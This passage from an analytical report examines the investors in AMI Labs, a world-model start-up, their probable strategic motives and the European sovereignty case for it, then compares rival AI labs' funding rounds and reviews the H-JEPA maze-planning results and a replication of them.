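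Nvidia also builds world models. It offers a set called Cosmos to companies that make robots and self-driving cars. Cosmos takes the generative approach that LeCun rejects. Developers can use it to predict what will happen in a scene, or to create artificial scenes for training their machines. Ming-Yu Liu, a vice-president at Nvidia's Cosmos Lab, told Goldman to think of world models as a "generative training facility", and compared them to the simulation in *The Matrix* where the hero learns kung fu.

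Nvidia has gone further with DreamZero, a model with 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It generates a robot's movements together with video of what several cameras should record as the robot moves. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a trial by the robotics company Telexistence to test whether DreamZero would do better at shop work than the models already in use. AMI hopes to win customers like Telexistence, and Nvidia is already working with them.

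Some evidence suggests that JEPA is the more efficient method. In 2025 Meta researchers, including LeCun and AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat, compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos on a robot arm. Planning each action took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2 and four minutes with Cosmos, which had to generate video for every action it considered. The researchers had designed V-JEPA 2 themselves, and both methods have since advanced, but the difference is large and has an obvious cause.

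Nvidia might therefore sell fewer chips per robot if LeCun is right. The generative approach can use a lot of hardware. Goldman reports that Oliver Cameron, chief executive of the American start-up Odyssey, has said each user of its Odyssey 2 model needs their own H200 chip. A thousand people using it at once would need up to $40 million worth of chips. But cheaper planning could also lead companies to build many more robots, which would help Nvidia, so it is hard to say which method Nvidia should prefer.

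Sacra's *NVIDIA Investor and Competitor to AMI* argues that Nvidia is supporting the whole field while selling a platform, Cosmos, that could take some of AMI's business. If robot makers find Cosmos good enough, they will have less reason to pay AMI. Nvidia would then lose a little as a shareholder but probably gain more as a supplier.

Nvidia can back several approaches to AI at once, and its investments suggest that it is doing so. Its venture arm joined Amazon and AMD's venture arm in a €267 million round for Odyssey in June 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). Nvidia has also invested in Runway, whose world models generate video, and in LLM companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI.

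Nvidia probably knows more about world models than most of AMI's other investors, but it backs nearly everyone, so its investment reveals little about what it knows. Suppose AMI starts with a 10% chance of success, and Nvidia invests in 90% of the prominent laboratories that will succeed and 85% of those that will fail. Its investment should then raise the estimate only to 10.5%. A refusal would be rarer and so more informative, and should lower the estimate to about 7%.

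### Toyota Ventures and Samsung

Toyota Ventures has an unusually good source of advice on AMI's science because it began in 2017 as a subsidiary of Toyota Research Institute, the carmaker's robotics and AI laboratory. Toyota (2021) announced two new $150 million funds for the firm, bringing the total it managed to more than $500 million. By then it had invested in 38 companies. Toyota Ventures' *We are Explorers Seeking Disruptors and Innovators* quotes a press description of the firm as looking for small start-ups whose technology might be lucrative and help Toyota's operations.

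AMI had few employees but raised $1.03 billion. If Toyota Ventures had matched SBVA's €30 million (about $35 million), it would have used nearly a quarter of a $150 million fund. It probably invested less, unless it had a larger fund by 2026.

Toyota could use a good world model in its cars, factories and home robots. A self-driving car has to predict whether a child on the pavement will run into the road, and a factory robot has to predict what will happen if it grips a part slightly off-centre. Toyota Research Institute has worked on home robots for years, and LeCun told Reuters that a domestic robot would need some common sense about the physical world.

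The institute already trains robots using what it calls large behaviour models, which learn which movements to make from many human demonstrations of a task. In 2024 it began working with Boston Dynamics to use such models in Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot. Toyota's model could suggest movements, and a world model from AMI could predict which of them would work. Toyota could also get those predictions from Nvidia, which already supplies computers for Toyota's cars.

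An investment by Toyota Ventures doesn't mean that Toyota's engineers plan to use AMI's models. Machina Labs (2025), whose robots shape sheet metal, announced an investment from Woven Capital, Toyota's fund for more mature companies. On the same day, it announced a pilot with Toyota Motor North America to make customised body panels. AMI has announced only an investment, and it had no product for Toyota's engineers to try.

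AMI hasn't made clear which part of Samsung invested. It lists the investor simply as "Samsung", which could mean any of several companies, while Bloomberg identifies it as Samsung Electronics. AMI doesn't name a fund, whereas OXMIQ, a chip designer, named Samsung Catalyst Fund as a co-lead when it announced a $35 million round. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the decision came from venture investors looking for a return or from a division that wanted the technology.

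Several Samsung divisions might want AMI's models. Samsung makes phones, televisions and household appliances, and it is the largest shareholder in the Korean robot maker Rainbow Robotics. It also runs some of the world's most complicated factories, where a silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps to become chips and a small error in one step can ruin the work of the others. A model that could predict how a change of temperature or pressure would affect the finished chips would be very valuable to Samsung, even if it couldn't predict how everyday objects behave. Samsung also sells memory chips for AI computers, so it may earn a little from AMI's spending on computing.

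Samsung is expanding its own research in this area. In September 2026 it hired the Stanford AI scholar Juan Carlos Niebles to run its North America AI Center. *Samsung hires Stanford AI scholar to lead its AI development* (Shaik, 2026) describes the appointment as part of a shift towards physical AI (AI for machines that act in the real world). A stronger internal team could judge AMI's models better and make more use of them, but it might also build similar models of its own.

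That same month Samsung made a deal with another French AI company, Mistral AI. *Samsung taps Mistral AI models for semiconductor manufacturing* (Daws, 2026) reports that Samsung will use Mistral's models across its chipmaking and engineering operations and run them on its own premises. Mistral is best known for LLMs, which LeCun considers unsuited to factories.

This deal means that Mistral is already inside the kind of factory AMI hopes to serve, and that Samsung didn't wait for world models before putting AI there. It doesn't refute LeCun, because an LLM can help engineers write code or search technical documents without being able to predict what will happen to a wafer. Samsung's venture arm invested in Mistral in 2024, about two years before the deal. If AMI follows a similar path, its own contract with Samsung might not come until 2028.

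### Singapore and South Korea

LeCun called Singapore "a very important location for us" in remarks published by EDB, its development agency. He said AMI had many links and partners there, and praised the local talent. He also described the money from Temasek and Sea as important for AMI, although neither investor has disclosed how much it invested.

The Singapore government owns Temasek, whose portfolio was worth S$434 billion in March 2025. If Temasek had matched Hiro Capital's €50 million, it would have invested less than 0.02% of its portfolio. Temasek has also invested in Anthropic, so it too has money in both LLMs and LeCun's alternative.

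Temasek owns companies that might use a world model, though it doesn't make anything that needs one itself. PSA, for example, runs container ports, where it has to predict how hundreds of cranes, lorries and ships will affect one another to avoid queues.

There is no evidence that Temasek invested in exchange for AMI opening an office in Singapore. Temasek says the government doesn't direct its investment decisions, and AMI had its own reasons to hire in Asia. One of its co-founders, Pascale Fung, is a professor in Hong Kong. Still, an office that employs AI researchers benefits Singapore and the government, which owns Temasek, whether or not JEPA works.

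AMI's Singapore office is small so far. The French Tech Journal lists 16 members of AMI's team, including two in Singapore. Min Lin, who heads the office, was a principal research scientist at Sea, and Brian Li worked on world models at ByteDance.

Sea therefore knew at least one senior member of AMI's staff well, just as Cathay and HV Capital knew LeBrun. It could judge Lin's ability from his work, and perhaps ask him about AMI's plans. It isn't clear whether Lin moved before or after Sea decided to invest. If he had already left, buying shares also let Sea keep some connection with his research.

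Some of Sea's businesses suit AMI's models better than others. Shopee, the shopping site, delivers huge numbers of parcels and could use better robots and forecasts. Garena, the games division, would probably get more from generative world models, because games need detailed scenes and AMI's models deliberately leave out most of that detail.

SBVA has been more open than Temasek or Sea about what it wants. The Korean firm describes itself as a strategic partner that will connect AMI with industry across Asia. When it announced its €30 million commitment, SBVA said it would support proof-of-concept projects with major corporations, which are small trials that let a company test a technology before deciding to buy it. SBVA also wants the robotics and manufacturing start-ups it has backed to adopt AMI's models early.

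SBVA could therefore profit if its AMI shares rise, and also if access to AMI's models makes the other start-ups it owns more valuable. The connection also helps it attract large companies as limited partners. SBVA says having Coupang and Doosan in its new fund gives it a "collaborative foundation" for spreading new kinds of AI.

Both companies would be well suited to a trial. Doosan makes industrial robots and power equipment. Coupang, which runs South Korea's largest online shop, says its warehouses use driverless forklifts and sorting robots. Forklifts that could predict when a badly stacked pallet will fall would save Coupang money.

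Coupang advertised the deal under the headline "Coupang helps invest in AI innovation through AMI Labs", but its stake is probably tiny. If a third of SBVA's €30 million came from the new fund, and Coupang supplied a tenth of that fund, its share of the investment would be €1 million, or about 0.026% of AMI. It is also a little unclear which fund Coupang's money went through. SBVA calls the new fund the Alpha AI Architecture Fund, while Coupang says it committed money to SBVA's Alpha Korea Sovereign AI Fund. These could be the same fund or two different ones.

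At least one other Korean firm, FuturePlay, joined the round. It announced this on 19 March, citing the make-up of AMI's team, according to The Asia Business Daily's *FuturePlay Invests in AI Luminary Yann LeCun's "AMI Labs"*. Neither AMI's list nor the French Tech Journal's tracker includes FuturePlay, so the tracker is incomplete. The tracker does include Anshul Agarwal, a managing director at LG Technology Ventures, but he invested as an individual angel, which doesn't make LG a shareholder.

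Seven months after the round, LeCun was in Seoul to speak about industrial AI. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he said South Korea's manufacturing industry and researchers could help develop world models. Korean manufacturers have the kind of data AMI needs, but they may not want to give it to a foreign start-up that also works with their competitors.

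LeCun advises Project Tapestry, a separate project that is trying to solve this problem. It is led by the AI Alliance and uses federated learning. Each company trains a copy of the same model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model. The organisers then combine the changes from all the companies into a better version. The original data never leaves the company, although the changes can sometimes reveal something about it. AMI could offer Samsung or Toyota a similar arrangement, but there is no public evidence that it has.

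### Has any of them signed a deal with AMI?

No contract, trial or data-sharing agreement between AMI and any of these investors seems to have become public by early December 2026. The public information consists of plans, general remarks and guesses, which are easy to mistake for deals. The table includes one guess from Sacra's *Investors as Strategic Design Partners*, an analyst's article about AMI's shareholders.

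| Possible partner of AMI | Where the idea comes from | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota and Samsung | WIRED's interview with LeCun, quoted by Slashdot | A plan |
| Large companies in Asia | SBVA's announcement | Planned trials, with no companies named |
| "Partners" in Singapore | LeCun's remarks, published by EDB | A claim, with no partners named |
| Nvidia, Toyota, Samsung and two French family groups | Sacra | An analyst's guess |
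| Nabla | Nabla's agreement with AMI | An announced partnership, but Nabla is not a known investor in AMI |

Sacra argues that AMI has chosen shareholders who can supply data and test its models in cars, factories and electronic devices. It expects a series of narrow deals, each in one industry. This is plausible and matches LeCun's plan to start with a few partners. Sacra's main proof that AMI can turn its shareholders into customers is Nabla, but this example is weaker because that partnership came through LeBrun. Persuading Toyota or Samsung to become customers will be much harder.

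A company may also keep a trial secret, especially if it involves problems in its own factories, but AMI and SBVA would have good reasons to announce a project with a famous manufacturer. In June 2026 the launch notice was still the only entry on AMI's updates page.

The lack of a deal is not yet a bad sign. LeCun said in March that AMI could start talking to corporate partners within six to twelve months, or between September 2026 and March 2027. Signing a contract would normally take longer. If AMI still has no industrial partner by the end of 2027, it will be harder to believe that these investors bought their shares mainly to use its technology.

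A paid trial at Toyota or Samsung would be better evidence for JEPA than either company's investment, because engineers could compare a working model with Cosmos and their own software before deciding whether to pay for more.

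## Why did France's state bank and business families invest?

AMI's French investors don't seem to have announced any trials with the company either, and several would have little use for its technology. Besides Cathay Innovation, AMI named eight: the state investment bank Bpifrance, the advertising group Publicis, and six that invest the money of a billionaire or a business family. None of the eight appears to have disclosed how much it invested.

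The table shows whose money each investor invests and whether it has also backed Mistral AI, France's leading LLM company. The usefulness column is a rough judgment, because these investors have not explained how they might use AMI's models.

| Investor | Whose money it is | Likely usefulness of world models | Known stake in Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZEBOX Ventures | CMA CGM, which the Saadé family controls | High: ships, ports and warehouses | Yes, through CMA CGM |
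| Groupe industriel Marcel Dassault | The Dassault family | High: aircraft and engineering software | None |
| Association Familiale Mulliez | The Mulliez family | Moderate: shops and warehouses | None |
| Xavier Niel | His own, mostly from telecoms | Moderate: networks and data centres | Yes |
| Publicis Groupe | A listed company | Low | None |
| Aglaé | The Arnault family | Low | None |
| Artémis | The Pinault family | Low | None |
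| Bpifrance Digital Venture | The French state | None of its own | Yes, through Bpifrance |

### Industrial groups and family fortunes

CMA CGM, one of the world's largest container shipping companies, may have the clearest industrial reason to invest. Its planners choose routes and speeds days ahead, and a model that predicted how weather, fuel use and port congestion affect one another could save money on every voyage. In 2025 the company also signed a five-year contract with Mistral worth €100 million. That contract is much stronger evidence that CMA CGM wants Mistral's technology than its stake in AMI is that it wants world models.

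The Dassault family's group controls Dassault Aviation, which builds fighter aircraft and business jets. It is also the largest shareholder in Dassault Systèmes, whose software lets engineers simulate products before building them. A detailed simulation solves the equations of physics and can take hours. A world model trained on earlier simulations might give a rough answer in seconds, which could improve Dassault Systèmes' software or draw customers away from it. Either possibility would give the group a reason to own part of AMI.

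The Mulliez family's businesses include Auchan supermarkets, Decathlon sports shops and the DIY chain Leroy Merlin. Better robots would help in their warehouses, but retailers normally buy robots from specialists and don't need a relationship with the laboratory that trained the software.

Publicis has a less obvious use for AMI's models. Advertisements, like Garena's games, need realistic detail, so a generative video model would probably be more useful. A personal connection is a plausible explanation for the investment. The French Tech Journal notes that Laurent Solly, AMI's chief operating officer, ran the advertising sales business of the television group TF1 before joining Meta. Agencies such as Publicis buy advertising from both companies, so Solly probably knew the group well. Nobody has said publicly how Publicis came to invest.

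The Arnault and Pinault families seem to be mainly investing their wealth. Aglaé Ventures' *Building the next generation of enduring companies* says the firm is backed by Agache, Bernard Arnault's main investment company. The money doesn't come from LVMH, the luxury group Arnault controls, although reports often link Aglaé to it. Aglaé also says it makes its investment decisions independently, so Arnault may have had little to do with this one. It is unclear whether the "Aglaé Lab" on AMI's list is a separate fund.

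The Arnault family has invested in technology for about 20 years, and Aglaé Ventures lists Netflix, Airbnb and Spotify among the companies the group has backed. Aglaé made more than 150 investments in seven years, according to Fortune's *Bernard Arnault has quietly invested in five AI startups this year* (2024). In 2024 it backed five AI companies, including Lamini, an American company that helped businesses build their own LLMs. If Aglaé matched SBVA's €30 million, it would be investing less than 0.03% of the family's fortune of more than €100 billion.

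The World Economic Forum's *Groupe Artémis* lists the auction house Christie's, the Château Latour vineyard and the cruise line Ponant among Artémis's holdings besides Kering. A family with such varied businesses doesn't need an industrial reason to buy shares in another company. Like Bezos, it can also wait longer than a venture fund for the research to produce a return.

These investors may not have decided independently. Niel's partner is Delphine Arnault, Bernard's daughter. The French Tech Journal also lists Drysdale Ventures, a small French fund, as investing in AMI alongside Niel and Aglaé.

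### The state bank

Bpifrance lends to companies, guarantees their loans and buys their shares. It also helps carry out France 2030, the state's investment plan, according to a French government press release. Its AMI stake belongs to Digital Venture, its team for young technology companies.

*Bpifrance Digital Venture*, a Motherbase directory entry, puts that team's usual investment at between €200,000 and €10 million and its newest fund at €350 million. An investment of €10 million would be 1.1% of AMI's round and would buy about 0.26% of the company. Bpifrance could have made an exception for a record round, but it has another fund, Large Venture, for bigger investments, and AMI doesn't name that fund.

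The French Tech Journal's directory ranks daphni as the second-largest French institutional investor. Cathay was probably the largest, since it co-led the round, which would mean that Bpifrance invested less than daphni. But this holds only if the directory counts a state bank as an institutional investor, and the French Tech Journal doesn't say whether it does.

Bpifrance's chief executive, Nicolas Dufourcq, posted on X on the day of the launch that the bank was proud to be a shareholder in a company capable of revolutionising AI. The main source for the post is Blockchain.News' *Bpifrance Backs AMI* (2026), an apparently machine-written article that also speculates that AMI might make generative AI. Dufourcq's enthusiasm fits the bank's wider policy. A year earlier, Bpifrance (2025) had announced a €10 billion plan for AI, which Dufourcq presented as a way to make France a global player.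 A €10 million stake in AMI would be a thousandth of that amount.

Digital Venture's stated mission is to fund "the best French entrepreneurs". A private fund that believed in world models could choose between AMI, World Labs and General Intuition, but Bpifrance couldn't, because the other two are American. Its stake therefore suggests that it saw AMI as a good French company to own, not that it had compared JEPA with generative world models and preferred JEPA.

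Bpifrance usually takes minority stakes alongside private investors, partly because European rules restrict subsidies to companies. Paying the same price as a private fund helps it show that it isn't subsidising a company. This is a sensible safeguard for taxpayers, but it means Bpifrance relies to some extent on other investors' judgment of what AMI is worth.

### The case for a European AI company

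President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the round on X, writing that LeCun was turning a new page in AI and adding, "This is the France of researchers, builders and the bold" (Digital Journal's *French AI startup AMI announces $1 bn raised in funding*). A month earlier, at an AI summit in India, he had repeated his wish for Europe to help "shape the rules of the game" (Modern Ghana's *French startup raises $1 billion to shift AI research into 'high gear'*). In June the economy ministry added AMI to the Next40, its list of the most innovative French start-ups (Boursorama's *IA*, 2026). AMI had no product, so the size of its round probably had a lot to do with its selection.

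LeCun had already given the government a flattering argument in December 2025, when he said that research like his had to happen outside Silicon Valley. Aruco reports that he named Paris as the place for it while speaking at AI-Pulse, a conference organised by Scaleway, the cloud computing company of Niel's Iliad group. Scaleway rents out AI chips, so Niel might also earn money from AMI as a supplier, although there is no public sign of a contract.

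The policy argument for companies like AMI is that they could make Europe less dependent on American AI. If European factories, hospitals and armies come to rely on American AI, the profits and much of the expertise stay in the United States, and the US government gains the power to cut off Europe's access. A government might therefore support a European company with competitive technology even at a mediocre financial return.

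In June 2026, the American government suspended foreign users' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which made the danger of being cut off much more real. The suspension can't explain investments made in March, but it strengthened the case for them. FW.MEDIA's *Le jour où la Silicon Valley a compris qu'elle n'était pas souveraine* (2026) argues that the American laboratories suffered too, because their valuations assume they can sell to the whole world. An investor who accepts that argument might want to own some AI companies outside the United States just to spread the political risk.

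European customers seem less worried than their governments. The consultancy Sia and the pollster OpinionWay surveyed about a thousand business leaders, and 73% said the suspension had not changed their position. Only 11% named sovereignty, meaning independence from foreign suppliers, among their criteria for choosing an AI product, up two points. FW.MEDIA's *IA : l’Europe n’a plus un problème de diagnostic* (2026), which reports the survey, points out that a company has to stay competitive today and cannot pay for Europe's industrial policy by itself.

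This casts some doubt on LeCun's expectation that demand for an alternative to American and Chinese AI would help AMI. But the leaders surveyed were choosing among existing products. A manufacturer that has to hand over years of machine data may care more about where its supplier is based than a company that wants a chatbot does.

AMI would not make Europe independent. It will probably train its models on American chips, whose export the US government can restrict, and it does some of its research in New York, where American law applies. A government can still value reducing one dependence while others remain.

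The French state could not easily have funded such a company by itself. In June it announced €655 million of investment in AI, a sum that Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) calls derisory next to American spending. AMI alone had raised over a third more than that in March. Because private investors provided most of AMI's money, Bpifrance could support the company cheaply by taking a small stake.

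### Do these investors prefer world models to Mistral?

At least three of AMI's French investors also own shares in Mistral, which develops LLMs, either directly or through a related company. Bpifrance, Niel and Rodolphe Saadé, who runs CMA CGM, all backed Mistral's first round in June 2023, and CMA CGM joined its next round that December. These investments make it less likely that the French investors chose AMI because they thought LLMs were a dead end.

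Bpifrance has continued to invest in French AI. In September 2026, six months after AMI's launch, it joined Mistral's €3 billion round, which was more than three times the size of AMI's and valued Mistral at more than €21 billion post-money. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) reports that Nvidia also invested and that Samsung led the round. This means even France's best-known AI company now relies on a Korean group for a large part of its funding.

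In 2023 Niel and Saadé also each promised about €100 million to Kyutai, a non-profit AI laboratory in Paris that they founded with support from Eric Schmidt. LeCun became one of its scientific advisers, so they had a chance to learn about his ideas well before AMI existed. Their backing of Kyutai and Mistral suggests that they want Paris to have several strong laboratories, whichever method succeeds.

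Aglaé invested in H, a French AI company founded by former DeepMind researchers, though it isn't a known shareholder in Mistral. *French AI startup backed by Arnault plans to raise more funds* (Berthelot, 2024) reports that Samsung and Schmidt also backed H. Aglaé also buys shares in American start-ups, so it seems to want AI companies in general, and French ones when they are available.

Artémis, Publicis and the Dassault and Mulliez families are the most likely to have invested because they prefer world models, since none of them has a known stake in Mistral. But a family that missed Mistral's cheap early shares in 2023 might just have wanted to invest early this time. Some could also own unreported Mistral shares.

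The comparison has also become less clear since March. In May 2026 Mistral bought Emmi, a start-up whose models learn to solve the equations that describe physical processes such as airflow around a car. Mistral then announced a set of tools for industrial engineers (Deutscher, 2026, *Mistral reportedly seeking $3.5B funding round amid physics AI push*). Emmi's models aren't designed like a standard LLM. They suit Dassault's aircraft design work better than a JEPA trained on video would, while AMI's plans have more to do with predicting how a machine will behave once it is running. An investor who wants AI for French industry could reasonably own both Mistral and AMI.

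### How French will AMI stay?

Three of AMI's four offices are outside France, and Paris may not be the largest. Of the 13 people whose location the French Tech Journal gives, five are in New York and four in Paris, not counting LeCun, who works in both. The New York staff include the chief science officer and the head of pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training a model). AMI planned to grow quickly, so the balance may have changed.

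The French investors would have little power to bring those jobs to France. If all eight had matched SBVA's €30 million, they would have supplied €240 million, or 27% of the round, and own about 6.1% of AMI. If the older shares with ten votes each still exist, the eight would have roughly 1% of the votes. Any vetoes in their contracts would more likely protect their money than let them decide where AMI hires.

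The French investors also could not be sure that AMI would stay in French hands. LeBrun sold VirtuOz, which made customer service chatbots, to the American company Nuance, and later sold Wit.ai to Facebook. AMI is much larger and has more political support, so its founders may be less willing to sell. But if the research disappointed and an American company made a good offer, most of the shareholders, including the French families, would have a financial reason to accept.

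The state's power to block foreign takeovers is a stronger tool than Bpifrance's shares. A foreign buyer needs the economy ministry's permission to take control of a French company in certain sensitive fields, which can include AI research. In 2020 France used this power to stop the American company Teledyne from buying Photonis, which makes components for night-vision equipment. The government could therefore try to block a sale of AMI to a foreign buyer even if Bpifrance owned no shares in it, though it could not stop researchers from leaving for a competitor.

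## How has AMI Labs fared since the round, compared with its rivals?

Nine months after its seed round, AMI had published some promising research, but it does not appear to have announced a product, any revenue or new funding. Several rivals had raised similar sums by then, and AMD had agreed to buy one of them, World Labs.

The table lists one large round for each company, and their work varies. World Labs makes generative world models, and Emulate's founders worked on Genie, Google DeepMind's generative world model. Physical Intelligence makes AI models that control robots, while Thinking Machines Lab works mainly on LLMs. Flapping Airplanes is trying to train AI on far less data. Ineffable Intelligence, the London laboratory of David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, aims to build AI that teaches itself in digital environments without human data.

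| Company | Amount and date | Valuation | Lead or main investors | Product at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | $4.53 billion, post-money | Cathay, Greycroft, Hiro, HV, Bezos Expeditions | None |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion, June 2025 | $12 billion | Andreessen Horowitz | None |
| Physical Intelligence | $600 million, November 2025 | $5.6 billion | CapitalG | Robot models, some free to download |
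| World Labs | $1 billion, February 2026 | About $5 billion, from reports of the talks | AMD, Autodesk, Nvidia and Sea, among others | Marble, which generates 3D scenes |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion, by July 2026 | $5.1 billion, post-money | Sequoia, Lightspeed, Index, DST Global | None |
| Emulate | Up to $700 million, **in talks only**, September 2026 | Not settled | Index and Lightspeed, if the deal closes | None known |
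| Flapping Airplanes | $1 billion, October 2026 | $6 billion | GV, Sequoia and Index backed its January round | None known |

The Emulate figures come from *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026), and the final deal could be quite different.

AMI's valuation is the lowest of the six completed rounds, though smaller world model companies were worth less. Odyssey, for example, was valued at $1.45 billion in its June round (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*).

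Headline valuations can also mislead. Huxiu's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026), republishing a Forbes report, reports that Ineffable sold shares in two instalments. Sequoia and others first paid $11 million at a pre-money valuation of about $55 million. About a month later, Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion.

If Ineffable issued no other shares, the first $11 million bought a sixth of the company, a stake that the second sale diluted to about 13%. Together, the investors would have paid $1.11 billion for about 35% of Ineffable, at an average valuation of $3.2 billion rather than $5.1 billion. AMI's investors therefore seem to have paid a higher average price than Ineffable's, unless AMI also made an unreported early sale at a low price.

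AMI has probably also lost its record for Europe's largest seed round. Huxiu reports that Ineffable's $1.1 billion round, about 7% bigger than AMI's, was called the largest ever in Europe. AMI could keep the record only if the $11 million counted as Ineffable's seed round and the $1.1 billion as a later round. That distinction is technically fair, but the two sales were only about a month apart.

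The sale of World Labs may matter more to AMI's shareholders than the record does. AMD's price of $8.2 billion shows that a large company will pay billions for a world model lab. If AMI sold for the same amount before issuing more shares, its investors would get back about 1.8 times their money. But World Labs had a product and took the generative approach, so its price is weak evidence of what a buyer would pay for JEPA research.

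### The firms missing from AMI's list

Nvidia is the investor AMI most often shares with its rivals. It often backs many laboratories at once, and has invested in World Labs, Thinking Machines Lab and Odyssey. Sea invested in World Labs a month before AMI announced its round, and Eric Schmidt backed World Labs in 2024. Jeff Bezos owns shares in Physical Intelligence and runs Prometheus.

Four large venture firms that backed these rivals are not among AMI's 26 named investors. Andreessen Horowitz led Thinking Machines Lab's round and co-led World Labs' first one. Sequoia and Index invested in both Ineffable and Flapping Airplanes. Lightspeed invested in Ineffable and was in talks to co-lead Emulate's round with Index.

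The reason these firms are missing matters a lot. In the earlier example, which gave AMI a 10% chance of success, four independent refusals would cut the estimate to about 2%. If AMI never offered these firms shares, the estimate would stay at 10%.

There is no public evidence that any of them refused. Refusals usually stay private, though some come out later. One investor told Forbes that Silver pitched Ineffable in a half-hour Zoom call without slides and left the investor's firm with more questions than answers. No similar account of AMI's pitch seems to have appeared.

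The founders may have turned some firms away, since they seem to have had more willing investors than they needed. They wanted to offer an alternative to American AI, which might have counted against a big Californian firm. But they accepted Greycroft and Bezos Expeditions as co-leads, so they clearly did not exclude investors just for being American.

The best explanation for Andreessen Horowitz's absence is that it had owned part of World Labs, a rival, since 2024. Venture firms often avoid backing two direct competitors because founders don't want to share their plans with a rival's shareholder. This is a guess, since the firm doesn't appear to have said why it didn't invest.

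The same explanation is weaker for the other three. Sequoia and Index already owned shares in Flapping Airplanes in March, but it doesn't compete closely with AMI. The Emulate talks became public six months after AMI's round. If that deal closes, Index and Lightspeed will have backed two laboratories founded by former DeepMind researchers, so they don't seem to limit themselves to one. The evidence doesn't favour any of the three explanations for these firms.

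The rivals' fundraising is also weak evidence about their technology. According to Huxiu, some funds that missed the chance to invest in OpenAI and Anthropic see the new laboratories as a second chance and will pay high prices for their shares. Some also expect to sell those shares to other investors while demand is still high.

### From 18% to 73% in a simulated maze

AMI's best-known result since the round is *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), published in October. It tackles a weakness of earlier JEPA models, which plan in small steps. Errors in each predicted step carry into the next, so long plans soon become unreliable. The number of possible plans also grows with every step.

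All five authors, including LeCun and his co-founder Michael Rabbat, list AMI as an affiliation. The lead author, Wancong Zhang, is LeCun's doctoral student and became a research intern at AMI in May, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026).

H-JEPA stacks several world models. The lowest level predicts a short way ahead, and each step at a higher level covers twice as much time as a step at the level below. Each level has its own kind of summary. The researchers trained all the levels together, without showing the system what counts as success.

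The main test was a simulated maze that a four-legged robot had to cross. The top level of the system searches for a rough route to the goal, and the first place on that route becomes the target for the level below. That level plans how to reach the target and sets a nearer one for the level beneath it. The lowest level selects the leg movements. After a few movements, the system observes the maze again and makes a new plan.

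In this maze, the higher levels learned to keep the robot's position and drop most of the detail about its legs. This illustrates LeCun's argument that a model should leave out what it can't predict. Leg positions change too quickly to predict far ahead, and a planner choosing between two corridors doesn't need them.

LeWM, a one-level JEPA, reached the goal in 18% of attempts. H-JEPA reached it in 39% with two levels, 73% with three and 63% with four. The three-level version also needed less computing to plan than LeWM. The figures are averages over three separately trained copies of each model, each tested on the same 50 tasks.

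Zhang and colleagues then tested what produced the gain. They built a version of an earlier system, HWM, that also plans in stages but uses the same kind of summary at every level. With three levels, it succeeded a little more than half as often as H-JEPA. They also had the lowest level plan alone, using the top level's summary to measure its distance from the goal, and it succeeded 22% of the time. H-JEPA's high score therefore depended both on planning in stages and on using a different kind of summary at each level.

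All the models in the maze comparison were JEPAs, and LeCun had co-written the original papers on LeWM and HWM. The result shows that AMI's researchers improved on their own earlier approach. The comparison didn't include a generative world model such as Nvidia's Cosmos, so it doesn't show whether JEPA beats one.

H-JEPA was also less impressive on other tasks. When it had to push a T-shaped block into place, two levels did at least as well as one, but three did badly. The researchers think the recordings were too short, which left the three-level model with only 58% of the training examples that LeWM had. In both simulated object-handling tasks, the higher levels did not learn to drop fast-changing detail as they had in the maze. That is a concern for AMI because much factory work involves handling objects.

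The only real-world data came from recordings of people operating robot arms. H-JEPA planned movements for 16 clips, and the researchers scored how closely each plan matched the human operator's movements. The two-level model beat the one-level model, but no robot carried out the plans. The researchers also had to add an objective that trained the model to identify which action connected two moments. Without it, the model mostly learned to recognise the background and scored zero.

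### What happened when another team tried it

A month later, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University retrained H-JEPA with the official settings in *WARP-JEPA*. They got 59% with three levels in the maze, well short of 73%. They then kept the trained world models unchanged and replaced the part that searches for a plan.

| Levels | H-JEPA's published result | Retrained by Li and colleagues | Retrained, with the new planner |
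|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18% | Not included | Not included |
| Two | 39% | 45% | 79% |
| Three | 73% | 59% | 81% |
| Four | 63% | 62% | 84% |

The gap at three levels is larger than chance would normally produce, and its cause is unclear. But the results for two and four levels are close to the originals, so the replication partly supports H-JEPA. If a one-level model again scored 18%, three levels would still have more than tripled the success rate.

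The last column shows that, with the new planner, going from two levels to three added only two percentage points. Much of the original jump from 39% to 73% may therefore have come from the third level making up for a poor planner. Li and colleagues did not try a similar planner on a one-level model, so it is unclear how much of the hierarchy is necessary.

They also criticised H-JEPA's planning method, which starts with many random plans and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the predicted distance from the goal. In the three-level maze, this took 84 seconds per attempt on an Nvidia H200, even in simulation. The new planner learns from recorded behaviour to generate 32 promising plans, and the world model selects the best. That cut the time to about six seconds.

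A more basic problem is that a planner can exploit the world model's mistakes by finding plans that score well in the model but don't work. In the block-pushing task, the original method's plans typically had a predicted distance from the goal of 17 on the model's scale, compared with 215 for an expert's recorded actions. A lower distance should mean a better plan, yet the original method succeeded in only 42% of attempts.

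This matters for AMI's plan to sell to industry. In the example of the cup on the table, a robot could search thousands of pushes and choose the one whose effect the model gets wrong. The more pushes it searches, the more likely it is to find such an error. The new planner reduces this risk by staying close to behaviour it has seen, but it can't fix a bad world model. When the block-pushing system had four levels, it failed almost every time with either planner.

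### RoboJEPA, which came from Meta

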